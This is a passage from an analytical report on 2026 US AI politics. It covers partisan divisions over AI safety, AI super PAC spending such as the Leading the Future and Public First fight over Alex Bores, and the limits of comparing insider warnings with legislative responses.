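Another danger is that AI safety becomes one party's cause and the other party opposes it by habit. There are early signs of such a split, though it is not yet settled. Most members of Congress who called for action after Coxon's post were Democrats, and some asked Johnson to delay the House's recess until the House passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). After the elections Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, said technology executives would have to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas", Stanciuc reported. But Republicans lead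 or co-sponsor several of the main bills, and over the summer the Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania both moved to pause or restrict data centres.

### The industry's election spending

The AI industry has also spent heavily to elect legislators it likes through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

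The largest network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state ones. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its largest donors. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million.

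The main fight between Leading the Future and Public First was over Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's RAISE Act and was running for Congress. By Sledge's count, the two networks spent $21.3 million on his primary, about two-fifths of their total primary spending. By Stan's figures, Public First spent nearly twice as much supporting him as Leading the Future spent opposing him. Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

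Leading the Future did worse in November. It spent mostly on safe seats. Two super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million on a competitive Senate race in South Carolina, but their candidate lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Super PACs can discourage legislation even when they lose an election. White (2026) argues in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that cryptocurrency's super PACs, on which the AI networks modelled themselves, get much of their influence from legislators' fear of them. A state legislator who saw $8 million spent against Bores may decide not to write an AI bill, which would be hard to detect because there would be no record of it.

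There is little evidence that insiders provoked AI companies' midterm spending. In July, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) described its aim as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them. Leading the Future also began before the resignations and letters of 2026. But insiders who supported SB 1047 helped build pressure for state laws, so they may have contributed to the spending indirectly.

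### Limits of the comparison

Fourteen cases are too few to separate these explanations. The table lists seven features that might affect a result. Even if each is only present or absent, they can combine in 128 ways, so most combinations do not appear in the table. The table also leaves out any warning that a manager quietly acted on.

The attack on Hugging Face prompted a kill-switch bill and state investigations, and it also made Coxon's warning more believable. A researcher who compared only the warnings with the bills would find that they rose together, and might wrongly conclude that one caused the other.

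Nobody can know what Congress would have done if Coxon had stayed at Anthropic, but the closest comparison is the week before he left. On 4 September, when the attack had been public for more than six weeks, Irwin found legislators' minds "elsewhere" and the Senate in recess until the 14th. A week later, dozens of members were calling for action. OpenAI's chief scientist had also published a warning in the meantime, and the Senate was about to return anyway. Still, such a sharp change within days is the best evidence that a single resignation can redirect Congress's attention.
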